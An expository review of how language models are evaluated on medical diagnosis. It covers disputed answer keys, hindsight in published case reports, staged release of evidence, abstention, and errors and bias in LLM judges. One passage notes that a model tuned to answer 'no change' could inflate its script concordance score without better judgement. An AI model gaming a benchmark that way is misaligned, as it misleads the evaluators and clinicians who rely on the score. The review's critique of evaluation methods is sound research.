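Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* why the majority opinion of a divided panel makes a poor answer key. If experts agree with the majority on 60% of yes-or-no questions, another equally good expert should score about 60%, while someone tossing a coin should score 50%. On 100 such questions, the expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. If experts agree with the majority 90% of the time, the chance is 99%.

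Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, using three other radiologists as the experts. The experts were right 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 63% of the time when it split three to two. In finding medical devices such as tubes, the experts beat the AI models by more than 20 points of F1 on images the panel agreed on, but the models scored slightly higher on images that split the panel. The researchers therefore recommend reporting scores separately for cases with high and low agreement, since an overall average can make a weak model look as good as an expert.

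Suitable expert panels are rare. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 public cases reviewed by three dermatologists, but only 78 had images that all three could grade and opinions that could be separated by doctor. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) calculates the Brier score against a spread of expert opinion, but it simulates the nine dermatologists because no suitable public readings existed for those images.

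Medical schools have used panels for much longer. In a script concordance test, as already described, the participant rates how far a new finding should shift belief in a diagnosis. According to Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) in *Script Concordance Tests*, the format is meant for ambiguous situations that ordinary exams don't measure well. The usual scoring gives full credit for the panel's most popular answer and partial credit for the others. Suppose five of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and two choose +2. The credits are:

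+1: 5 ÷ 5 = 1

0: 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

+2: 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4

There is some evidence that these tests measure skill. When Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues gave one to 155 people for *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (2009), medical students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and qualified specialists 76.7. For the test of language models mentioned earlier, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), McCoy and colleagues drew 750 such questions from ten international collections. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often scored below senior trainees because they were overconfident.

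*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* shows, however, that participants can inflate their scores by answering 0, "no change", to every question. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it answer 0 more often, without improving its judgement.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the single label can answer that a confirmed outcome is more reliable than any panel's opinion, and the Mayo cases support them. In nine of the 25, doctors who had examined the patient gave a final diagnosis that included none of the diseases the pathologist found. The cases were chosen for a teaching conference, so this isn't a general error rate. But an answer key based on the doctors' opinions would have been wrong in all nine, and more opinions might only have made the mistake look more certain. Elangovan and colleagues similarly point out that an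 extra expert who settles a disagreement adds one more opinion, and a different expert might have settled it the other way.

Pathology establishes what the patient had, which is a strong reason to keep the confirmed diagnosis in the test. It is a weaker reason to use top-1 accuracy, because the model has to judge what the vignette makes likely, and a good judgement will sometimes turn out wrong. This defence of top-1 accuracy also applies only to cases with firm confirmation, and many open-access case reports rest on the treating doctors' opinion.

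The two sides could test their disagreement on the same cases. Researchers would choose published cases with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology or another decisive test. Several specialists who had never seen the reports would read the same vignettes as the models and assign probabilities to the possible diseases. This would avoid hindsight and show how many cases were ambiguous to a well-informed reader. At 15 minutes per reading, five specialists could each read 200 cases in a combined 250 hours.

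A cheaper, automatic measure isn't yet good enough. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues tested one on 392 case reports in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*. They used a small language model to calculate how predictable the name of each diagnosis was after the text of the case. Correct diagnoses were usually more predictable than the average wrong one for the same patient. But a correct diagnosis picked at random from the whole collection scored better than a randomly picked incorrect one only about two-thirds of the time. The measure also couldn't reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the strongest incorrect alternative, which is the comparison that matters in an ambiguous case.

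Researchers could use the specialists' probabilities to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, then rank the models within each group by top-1 accuracy and by Brier score, both measured against the confirmed diagnosis. If the two rankings matched, as those from the two scores in *DDx-TRACE* nearly did, one label would be enough for choosing between models. If they diverged on the ambiguous cases, top-1 accuracy would be rewarding lucky guesses, and benchmark builders would need to ask for probabilities or leave those cases out.

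## How much the written case gives away

Hindsight can affect how a case is written as well as which diagnosis is counted as correct. A doctor who writes up a case already knows how it ended and chooses what to include accordingly. The written case can therefore be easier to diagnose than the patient was, even if it never names the disease and ends before the test that confirmed it.

### From a patient's account to a case report

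Suppose a 41-year-old man tells a doctor in an emergency department:

> "My stomach's been bad on and off for weeks. It cramps up, then it goes. I haven't been to the toilet properly since the weekend. My back hurts too, but it always does. I'm worn out, but we've got a new baby and I've been doing up the house every evening. I've been living on ibuprofen. My brother had gallstones, so I thought it might be that."

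A case report on the same invented patient might begin:

> "A 41-year-old man presented with six weeks of colicky abdominal pain, constipation and fatigue. For three months he had been sanding old paint in a house built in 1905. His abdomen was soft. Haemoglobin was 10.1 g/dL, and a blood film showed basophilic stippling. Lipase, urinary porphobilinogen and a CT scan of the abdomen were normal."

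The report is accurate and stops before the blood test that proved the diagnosis, lead poisoning. But the writer has left out the baby, the bad back, the gallstones and the ibuprofen, even though ibuprofen can cause a bleeding ulcer, which would explain both the pain and the anaemia. The writer has also changed "doing up the house" to sanding old paint, which often contains lead, and included the three normal results because they count against other explanations, such as pancreatitis and porphyria, an inherited disorder that causes similar attacks of pain. Someone also had to think to examine the man's blood under a microscope, where dark specks called basophilic stippling are a well-known sign of lead.

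Editing the report can't undo all of this. Wu and colleagues keep only what the doctors knew before they had a working differential. That rule would remove the blood lead level, but it wouldn't restore the ibuprofen that the report left out.

Some of what makes the report easier is information a good doctor would have learned without hindsight, though. A doctor who asked the man about his evenings would have heard about the paint on the first night. To measure hindsight, researchers have to separate the effect of such information from the effect of the writer's selection.

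### Hospital records before and after the diagnosis

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) began to study how much the written case gives away, using the records of emergency patients at an American hospital. They gave four language models several descriptions of the same 1,053 patients and asked them to pick the most likely of 50 groups of common diagnoses.

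| What the models read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Arrival record: sex, complaint, vital signs, past illnesses, allergies, family history | 25.4% |
| Summary in the style of a benchmark, written by a language model | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Doctors write a discharge summary when the patient leaves, by which time they usually know the diagnosis. The benchmark-style summaries drew on the same records, and a filter had already removed any that stated the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues also deleted diagnostic terms from every description, accuracy fell by three to five points throughout, but the accuracy gaps between the descriptions stayed the same. Ordinary clinical words still helped the models. "Melena", for example, means black stools and points to bleeding in the gut without naming it.

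The gap of 14 to 20 points between the arrival record and the later texts is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight in this comparison, because the arrival record also lacks the patient's own story of the illness. The hospital database doesn't include emergency doctors' notes from the time, and a few minutes of questioning would have supplied some of what the later texts contain. A repeat on 1,091 other patients gave gaps of 11 and 18 points. All the models were fairly small, so that the team could run them itself. The comparison used discharge summaries, and the effect could be larger in case reports, whose writers also want to make a teaching point.

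Zhu and colleagues then let six models order examinations and see the real results. The models still scored 7 points higher on average when they started from the benchmark-style summary than from the arrival record, and 12.5 points higher when they started from the discharge history. But their ranking hardly changed between the arrival record and the summary, with only one of the 15 pairs of models swapping places. This supports researchers who use published cases to compare models, because hindsight seems to raise all the scores without changing the ranking much.

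The study is also relevant to SDBench, whose Gatekeeper is given the diagnosis and makes up test results. Giving similar simulators the diagnosis made their laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing. However, Zhu and colleagues didn't test the model the Gatekeeper runs on, or made-up scan and biopsy results.

### Releasing the case in stages

Another way to find out which parts of a case reveal the diagnosis is to release it gradually. For one CPC-Bench task, Buckley and colleagues divided each presentation into events. An event is a stretch of the story in which the patient is in one place, such as the three months at home before admission. The average case has about eight events. The models received up to five, one at a time, and listed possible diagnoses after each.

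After the first event, o3's list included the correct diagnosis in 27% of the 377 cases and GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth event, o3 had risen to about 55% and GPT-4o to about 39%. With the whole presentation, o3 reached 84%, so much of the useful evidence seems to arrive late, after the hospital has done more tests. The 27% is also an imperfect measure of what o3 could do with a patient's first complaint, because the writer of the case also chose what to include in the opening.

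Buckley and colleagues also removed the normal findings that a doctor has to look for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. This lowered top-1 accuracy by only two or three points on average. In the lead poisoning report, the same change would delete the normal lipase, porphobilinogen and CT scan but keep the paint and the stippling. The result suggests that normal findings aren't the main giveaway. It can't show that selection does little harm overall, because the abnormal findings, which the writer also selected, were still there. A model may also assume that anything a report leaves out was normal.

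Test results seem to matter most. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from NEJM cases and two sets of exam-style questions. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results and 16.6 without scans, but only by about 7 without the symptoms or without the physical examination.

*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 104 difficult cases released in three stages.

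| Stage | New information | Best accuracy for the leading diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complaint, history, vital signs, examination | 42.2% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| 2 | Basic blood tests and first scans | 55.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| 3 | Specialised tests and advanced imaging | 83.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

The last stage added 27 points, twice as much as the one before. Some of that rise comes from the way the team built the test. They rewrote cases from a teaching website and chose which facts to include at each stage, making sure that the evidence adequately supported the "true" diagnosis by the end. It's also unclear how decisive the last tests were, because the methods section excludes definitive tests from the third stage but the results section lists biopsies there.

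The same models needed much less information to diagnose common illnesses. On 60 such cases, the best models got 98.3% right from the history and examination alone. But doctors on the team had invented those cases with the answers in mind, and may have put enough clues in the history and examination to identify the diagnosis.

More information doesn't always help. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the hospital records of 301 patients who had surgery for liver, lung or breast disease. The models first received a radiologist's description of the scan, then the complaint or history, and finally the laboratory results. Accuracy rose from 64–68% to 72–76% in liver disease but showed no consistent gain in lung or breast disease, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. With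 about 100 patients for each organ, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The order also matters, because these models began with an expert's description of the most informative test, whereas those in the three-stage study received it later.

### Why CUPCase seems to disagree

Perets and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the first 20% of each report in CUPCase. It still picked the right option 76.8% of the time, which is 87% of its 87.9% accuracy with the full text. Its free-text score was 0.677, or 89% of the 0.764 it scored with the full text. In CPC-Bench, o3's score after the first event was only about a third of its score on the full presentation.

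The answer options explain part of the difference. A model that guessed at random would be right 25% of the time, but allowing for this doesn't change much:

share of the advantage over guessing that GPT-4o kept = (76.8 − 25) ÷ (87.9 − 25) = 82%

The list of options helps a model more, because the model can reject some wrong ones, such as the eye disorders listed as alternatives to Gorlin syndrome, after reading only 20% of the report. Perets and colleagues could have measured how much the options alone help by also giving them to GPT-4o without any case.

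The free-text result has a more serious problem. BERTScore, the similarity scale, gives a fairly high score to a wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one. When Perets and colleagues scored their own wrong options against the correct diagnoses, the options averaged between 0.680 and 0.695, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.677. A program that always answered with one of the wrong options would therefore get about 90% of GPT-4o's full score while getting every case wrong.

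The opening of a report can also contain more than a patient would say on arrival. A fifth of the median CUPCase case is roughly 125 words, enough for the complaint, the relevant history and perhaps an abnormal result. Perets and colleagues treated the first 20% as the early part of the illness because reports are generally chronological. But a writer can open with a scan from another hospital or a disease diagnosed years earlier. *DiagTrace* (2026), which turns case reports into interactive tests, instructs the model that prepares them not to treat the article's order as an established clinical timeline.

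For these reasons, CUPCase is poor evidence that models can diagnose from early information. CPC-Bench is more reliable on this point because the models had to name the disease and graders checked their answers.

### When the model has to request the tests

A model that reads a finished report also benefits from the hospital's choice of tests. Qiu and colleagues tested the same models on the same 957 MedR-Bench cases with and without the test results, a comparison that Microsoft's preprint on SDBench lacks. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-R1, was right in 89.8% of cases when it had every result in the report. When it started with only the history and examination, it was right in 71.8% of cases if it could request tests once and 76.2% if it could request them over several rounds. Having the hospital's tests chosen for it therefore raised its accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

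DeepSeek-R1 requested 43.6% of the tests in the report in its single round, the highest share of the five models. Further rounds didn't improve the choice of tests, partly because models kept requesting results they already had or that the simulated patient had said were unavailable. But a low share doesn't prove poor judgement, because the answer key is the list of tests the hospital's doctors ordered, which may include unnecessary ones. Qiu and colleagues also note that case reports rarely include the doctors' reasons for ordering tests.

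The simulated patient in MedR-Bench also had no results for tests missing from the report. A model that ordered a sensible alternative test got no result, whereas SDBench would have supplied an invented one. This rule may account for some of the gap in MedR-Bench, and could help explain why scores on SDBench don't show the same drop.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases. A haematologist wrote the cases from scratch, so no model could have read them before. Each case had three rounds: the first outpatient visit, the early days in hospital, and the planning of long-term treatment. The models could request one item of information at a time before giving a diagnosis, alternatives and a treatment plan.

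Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 68.1% across those three tasks. In each of the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the last round, they obtained only 26%, often stopping after one or two requests, even though that round contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69).

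Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is failing to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The drop in the last round is good evidence that models stop too early. But the correlation doesn't show how much their scores would rise if they asked for more, since a stronger model may be better at both asking and diagnosing. To measure that, Braitsch and colleagues would have had to give the models the complete files as well, as Qiu and colleagues did. The last round also required a more precise answer. Of 307 diagnoses that were fully correct in the first round, 156 were no longer fully correct by the third, mostly because the model had the right disease but not the exact subtype.

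### Saying that the evidence is insufficient

A doctor who has read only the opening of a case can reasonably say that it's too early to tell. On MedCaseReasoning or CPC-Bench, a model that gave this answer would get no credit, just as if it had named the wrong disease, so guessing can't lower its score. SDBench lets a model request more information, but the model must still give one diagnosis in the end.

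*ROUNDS* (2026), a test in which the evidence arrives over several turns, counts refusals to answer separately from wrong diagnoses. For *n* cases, *b* abstentions and *c* correct diagnoses:

accuracy on all cases = c ÷ n

abstention rate = b ÷ n

accuracy when the model answers = c ÷ (n − b)

Suppose one model answers all 100 cases and gets 60 right. A more cautious model abstains on 30 and gets 55 of the other 70 right. The first model has higher ordinary accuracy, 60% to 55%. But the cautious model is right 79% of the time when it answers, and makes 15 wrong diagnoses instead of 40. If a correct diagnosis earned one point, a wrong one lost one point, and an abstention scored zero, the cautious model would score 40 and the first model 20.

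Models seldom abstain without encouragement. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "I abstain", much as *CLEAR* did, and found that models almost never chose it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that offering an option to abstain made models abstain more safely, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. Removing the correct option leaves the evidence in place, however, so the diagnosis may still be obvious and the model only has to notice that it isn't on the list.

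In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts in each of 50 synthetic cases, without saying how much was missing. Each time, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 combinations of case and percentage, the three models didn't all choose the same action. Even with all the facts, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

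Caution prevented correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. Yang and Wu compared Qwen's choices with those it made when it could only diagnose or abstain. With the extra choices, it avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 correct ones. It also made some new diagnoses, both right and wrong, so its overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across models, which sometimes withheld a judgement that the evidence supported but more often judged too early.

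A test can fairly reward a model for declining to diagnose only if its answer key specifies when the evidence is insufficient, and the synthetic cases that Yang and Wu used have no such key. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests models with questions about patient records, accepts "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" as a correct verdict where it applies. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) includes invented patients whose memory problems fit Alzheimer's disease and depression equally well, and the grader checks whether the model asks for more information and lowers its confidence. Researchers could create a key for published cases by stopping each one at several points and having specialists who don't know the outcome decide when a diagnosis becomes reasonable.

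### Separating hindsight from information

Buckley and colleagues tested CaBot, running on GPT-5.4, on letters that doctors had written when referring patients with unexplained illnesses to a national research programme. In 26 of the letters, the doctor hadn't mentioned the diagnosis that the programme later confirmed or suggested. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for eight of those patients and put it first for six. The doctors wrote these letters without knowing the diagnosis, and the scores are much lower than those on CPCs. But other doctors had already failed to diagnose these patients, so the difference doesn't measure how much hindsight helps with a published case.

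A direct test would compare two accounts of the same patient. Zhu and colleagues say that notes from the time of admission would show how much of their gap is due to hindsight, and a hospital that publishes cases should have such notes. For each published case, a physician who didn't know the outcome would summarise the original records up to a fixed moment. The researchers would cut the published presentation at the same moment, give both versions to the same models and use the same grader. Both writers would have had the same facts and written in tidy prose, so the difference in accuracy would mostly reflect hindsight. Adding the raw notes as a third version would show how much the tidying helps.

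If the models lost only two or three points on the blind summaries, the complaint about hindsight would be minor. If they lost 15 or 20, a score on published cases would not be a usable estimate of how well a model diagnoses new patients. Researchers could still use those cases to compare models, provided the ranking stayed the same on both versions.

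## Whether free-text diagnoses can be graded reliably

A model's free-text diagnosis seldom matches the journal's wording, so a grader has to decide whether the two mean the same thing. In most recent tests, the grader is another language model. If it makes many mistakes, or more for some models than for others, the scores will be misleading even when the cases are good and the answer key is right.

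### Five answers to one case

Suppose the reference diagnosis is "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", an infection of the heart valves by a common bacterium, and five models give five different answers. The table shows the grade each answer would get under five grading methods. The grades in the last two columns follow the published wording of scales described below, and another grader might differ by a point.

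| Answer | Exact match | Diagnosis code | Word overlap | Bond scale (0–5) | SDBench rubric (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staph aureus endocarditis" (synonym) | No | Match | 0.44 | 5 | 5 |
| "Bacterial endocarditis" (broader category) | No | Match | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| "Infective endocarditis due to Streptococcus mitis" (wrong cause) | No | Match | 0.67 | 4 | 3 |
| "Infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus, plus sarcoidosis" (unrelated disease added) | No | One match, one extra | 0.86 | 5 | 3 |
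| "Non-bacterial thrombotic endocarditis" (different disease) | No | No match | 0.22 | 2 | 2 |

Exact matching rejects all five answers, including the synonym, so it works only when models have to choose from a fixed list of names.

Code matching converts both diagnoses into entries in a standard catalogue and compares the entries. This handles synonyms, but hospitals use these catalogues for records and billing, and the categories can be too broad for grading. The American catalogue has one main code for infective endocarditis and a separate code for the bacterium, so a program that compares only the main codes would accept a diagnosis that names the wrong bacterium. The program also has to find the right code, and the odd options for Gorlin syndrome in CUPCase show that such software can make mistakes.

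Text similarity is the cheapest method. In its simplest form, a program counts the words that two texts share:

word overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The three-word synonym shares two words with the six-word reference, so it scores 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 6) = 0.44. The answer with the wrong bacterium shares four words and scores 0.67, and the answer with sarcoidosis added scores highest.

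BERTScore, the similarity scale used for CUPCase, compares meanings rather than exact wording. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The program then pairs each piece of each text with the closest piece of the other and averages the similarities. "Staph" should therefore count as close to "Staphylococcus", but "Streptococcus" probably would too, because the two bacteria's names appear in similar sentences.

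The CUPCase results show that free-text grading can go badly wrong. Nine of the 13 models that Perets and colleagues tested gave free-text answers that scored lower than the test's wrong multiple-choice options. One of them, the medical model Meditron-70B, picked the right option 85.6% of the time on multiple choice but scored only 0.598 in free text. Two small Llama models that were one point apart on multiple choice scored 0.507 and 0.670 in free text. Much of this is probably due to wording, because the wrong options are short disease names, like the reference diagnoses, whereas a model may answer in a full sentence.

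### The Bond scale and the choice of cut-off

Bond and colleagues published a scale in 2012 for evaluating diagnostic software. A grader, usually a physician, reads the whole list of possible diagnoses and scores it as follows:

- 5: the list includes the final diagnosis.
- 4: it includes something very close, but not exact.
- 3: it includes something closely related that might have been helpful.
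- 2: it includes something related that was unlikely to help.
- 0: nothing on it is close.

No list can score 1. An unrelated extra diagnosis costs nothing, which is why the answer with sarcoidosis gets 5 in the table above.

Researchers still have to decide which scores count as correct, and that choice can matter more than the difference between models. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and a small Llama model the clinical summaries of 90 patients who had spent a median of 7.6 years without a diagnosis. Two physicians scored the models' lists of diagnoses independently and blind, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o's list contained the exact diagnosis for 13.3% of patients and the Llama model's for 10.0%. Including very close diagnoses, which scored 4 and named the right condition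 but not the right genetic subtype, raised these figures to 23.3% and 16.7%. Counting nine more patients as correct therefore raised GPT-4o's score by ten percentage points, while the two models differed by only about three points on exact diagnoses.

Buckley and colleagues found a similar spread when they ran CaBot on letters about 72 patients referred to the same network. CaBot's lists were right in 69% of cases if the broad category of disease was enough, but the same lists were right in only 64% if the specific disease or gene was required, and in 49% if that diagnosis also had to come first. In the blood cancer study described earlier, many answers lost full marks only because the model named the wrong subtype.

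Each of these criteria can be reasonable. A genetic subtype may determine which treatment works or whether relatives need testing in one disease, but change nothing in another. Readers can't tell from a single percentage which kind of detail the models missed.

### SDBench's rubric and its judge

Nori and colleagues based their cut-off for counting a diagnosis as correct on the consequences for the patient. Physicians wrote a five-point rubric covering the disease, its cause, its location in the body, and how specific and complete the answer is.

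| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same as the reference diagnosis or more specific, with no unrelated or incorrect additions |
| 4 | The right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong |
| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error in cause, location or essential detail, or with an unrelated diagnosis added |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance, such as a different disease in the same category |
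| 1 | No meaningful overlap |

An answer counts as correct if it scores 4 or more, because at that level the patient's management would be largely unchanged. This rule is better than one based on wording, but it requires medical judgement. Nori and colleagues give "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" as descriptions that could lead to the same treatment. But doctors normally choose an antibiotic for the particular bacterium, so a strict grader could consider its name essential and give the shorter answer a 3, which counts as incorrect.

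The judge that applied the rubric in the 2025 preprint was OpenAI's o3, which could read the full case file. To check it, Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses: 56 from the most accurate version of the orchestrator and 56 from the doctors who took part. They then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two graders will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

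Raw agreement between graders can be high just because nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all wrong. Kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders agree on 94 of 100 answers, and each accepts 90. Two graders who accepted 90% of answers at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. If each had accepted only 50, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. Shyr and colleagues report agreement of 88% or higher between their physicians, but most of the lists contained no exact or very close diagnosis, which makes agreement easier.

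For SDBench, kappa was 0.70 on the orchestrator's diagnoses and 0.87 on the doctors'. The physicians and the judge disagreed on five diagnoses in total, and in four of them the physicians thought the judge had rejected a correct answer. This is good evidence that the orchestrator's high score wasn't due to a lenient judge. If all four were the orchestrator's answers, its accuracy on those 56 cases should have been seven points higher. The sample is small, though, and a check by physicians from outside the company would be more convincing.

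### Three other judges

CPC-Bench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide whether the reference diagnosis appears in a model's list, and at what position. Buckley and colleagues compared its decisions with three physicians' on 1,467 lists from earlier studies. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians 86% of the time, and its F1 score was 89%. The sample is 13 times the size of SDBench's, so the estimate is more precise, but the agreement is lower.

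If F1 treats "correct" as the positive result, the two percentages imply that the physicians and GPT-4.1 both accepted about 57% of the lists, both rejected about 29%, and disagreed on 14%. We can't tell from these percentages how that 14% divides between correct lists that GPT-4.1 rejected and incorrect lists that it accepted.

GPT-4.1 also graded how well models chose the next test, and it agreed with physicians on 84% of 112 scores. That error rate is too high to establish that the four-point difference between o3 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet on this task is real.

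Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, show that changing the judge can change the score considerably. They had a small Qwen model answer 500 items from HealthBench, a test in which a judge checks open-ended answers to health questions against criteria written by experts. GPT-4.1, the official judge, gave the answers an average score of 0.247, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave the same answers 0.420. Repeated runs varied by less than 0.02, so random variation can't explain the gap.

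The HealthBench result shows that a score is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the judge, and that scores from different judges may not be comparable. It doesn't show that diagnosis scores would change by 70% with a new judge, because HealthBench judges have to assess long answers against several criteria, which is harder than deciding whether two names refer to the same disease. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem in their test, MR-Bench, by using multiple-choice questions about medicines and procedures from 1,000 hospital admissions. This makes grading repeatable, but the model no longer has to come up with the answer.

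In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tried to refine a language model's grading instructions so that its scores would match physicians'. In their test, models write second opinions on published NEJM cases. Six physicians rated these opinions for 110 cases from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, including factual accuracy, management and safety. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, then rated the same opinions. For each criterion, a search program repeatedly rewrote a short instruction to the judge and kept the version that brought its scores closest to the physicians' on 80 of the cases. They used the other 30 cases as a check.

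On those 30, the judge's average error fell from 0.86 points with no extra instructions to 0.78. Most of the improvement came from a few criteria. The error on factual accuracy fell from 1.22 with the best starting instruction to 0.63, while the error on safety rose slightly.

The worst result was for the quality of the final conclusion, the only criterion for which the judge could see the reference diagnosis. Its error there stayed at 1.67, whereas a judge that ignored the report and always gave 1.5 could never be wrong by more than 1.5 points. The published figure includes a penalty that may have raised it. The criterion also covers clarity, evidence and expressions of uncertainty, so the failure may have little to do with matching diagnoses. Still, a judge's good average performance clearly doesn't guarantee good performance on each criterion.

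Bokov and colleagues cite similar findings from other medical studies. In one, Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them, and combining several judges into a jury helped only a little.

### How judge error changes a score

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on two rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If p is the model's true accuracy, then:

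observed accuracy = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first part is the right answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the wrong answers that it lets through. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and two models whose true scores are 60% and 80%:

weaker model: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 65%

stronger model: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 80%

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. The weaker model gains because it gives more wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake. For the stronger model, the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the accuracy at which this happens:

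break-even accuracy = (1 − Sp) ÷ [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)] = 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 80%

This judge would overstate the scores of models below 80% and understate the scores of models above 80%, so the direction of its error can change as models improve.

Researchers can reverse the calculation if they know both rates. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

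corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the weaker model, this gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%, the true score.

The corrected score for CPC-Bench depends on how GPT-4.1's grading mistakes were split between accepting incorrect lists and rejecting correct ones, which is unknown. Suppose GPT-4.1 made mistakes on o3's lists at the same rates as on the lists the physicians checked. If all its mistakes were incorrect lists that it accepted, its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity about 67%, and o3's reported 84% would correspond to a true score of about 76%. If the mistakes were evenly split, the true score would be about 93%. The published accuracy and F1 score are compatible with both splits.

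Comparisons between models are more reliable. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, its errors shrink the gaps between models' scores and can reverse their order only by chance. The 26-point gap between o3 and Llama-3.1-405B on CPC-Bench would then understate the real difference.

The correction widens the margin of error, because the two rates it uses are themselves estimates. Suppose the weaker model answered 377 cases, and physicians had graded 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate those rates. The uncorrected score of 65% would have a margin of error of about five points, and the corrected score of 60% a margin of about eight. Adding test cases narrows the margin only up to a point. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and an observed score of 30%, researchers would need about 200 human-graded answers to get an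 interval narrower than ten points, even with unlimited test cases. They can reduce that grading somewhat by starting with a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer, right or wrong, contributes most to the uncertainty.

### Whether judges favour their own models or longer answers

The correction for grading errors goes wrong if the judge's error rates differ between models. For example, a judge might accept 95% of every model's correct answers, but 30% of model A's wrong answers and only 10% of model B's, perhaps because A comes from the same company as the judge and writes in a similar way.

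| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Observed accuracy | 69.0% | 64.4% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.80 | 65.3% | 59.2% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 60% | 64% |

The judge scores the worse model higher, and the shared correction widens this false lead from about five points to six. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with real answers to general exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for a Qwen model but only 1.09 for a Gemma model, barely above the 1 expected from guessing. Applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

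There are good reasons to look for such favouritism in medical grading, but there is little direct evidence of it. The SDBench judge is o3, and the best version of the orchestrator in the preprint also ran on o3. CPC-Bench uses an OpenAI model to grade other OpenAI models alongside models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. The SDBench check found that the judge erred mostly by being too strict, which is evidence against favouritism. But the orchestrator gave only around nine wrong answers on those 56 cases, too few to show whether o3 was unusually willing to accept them.

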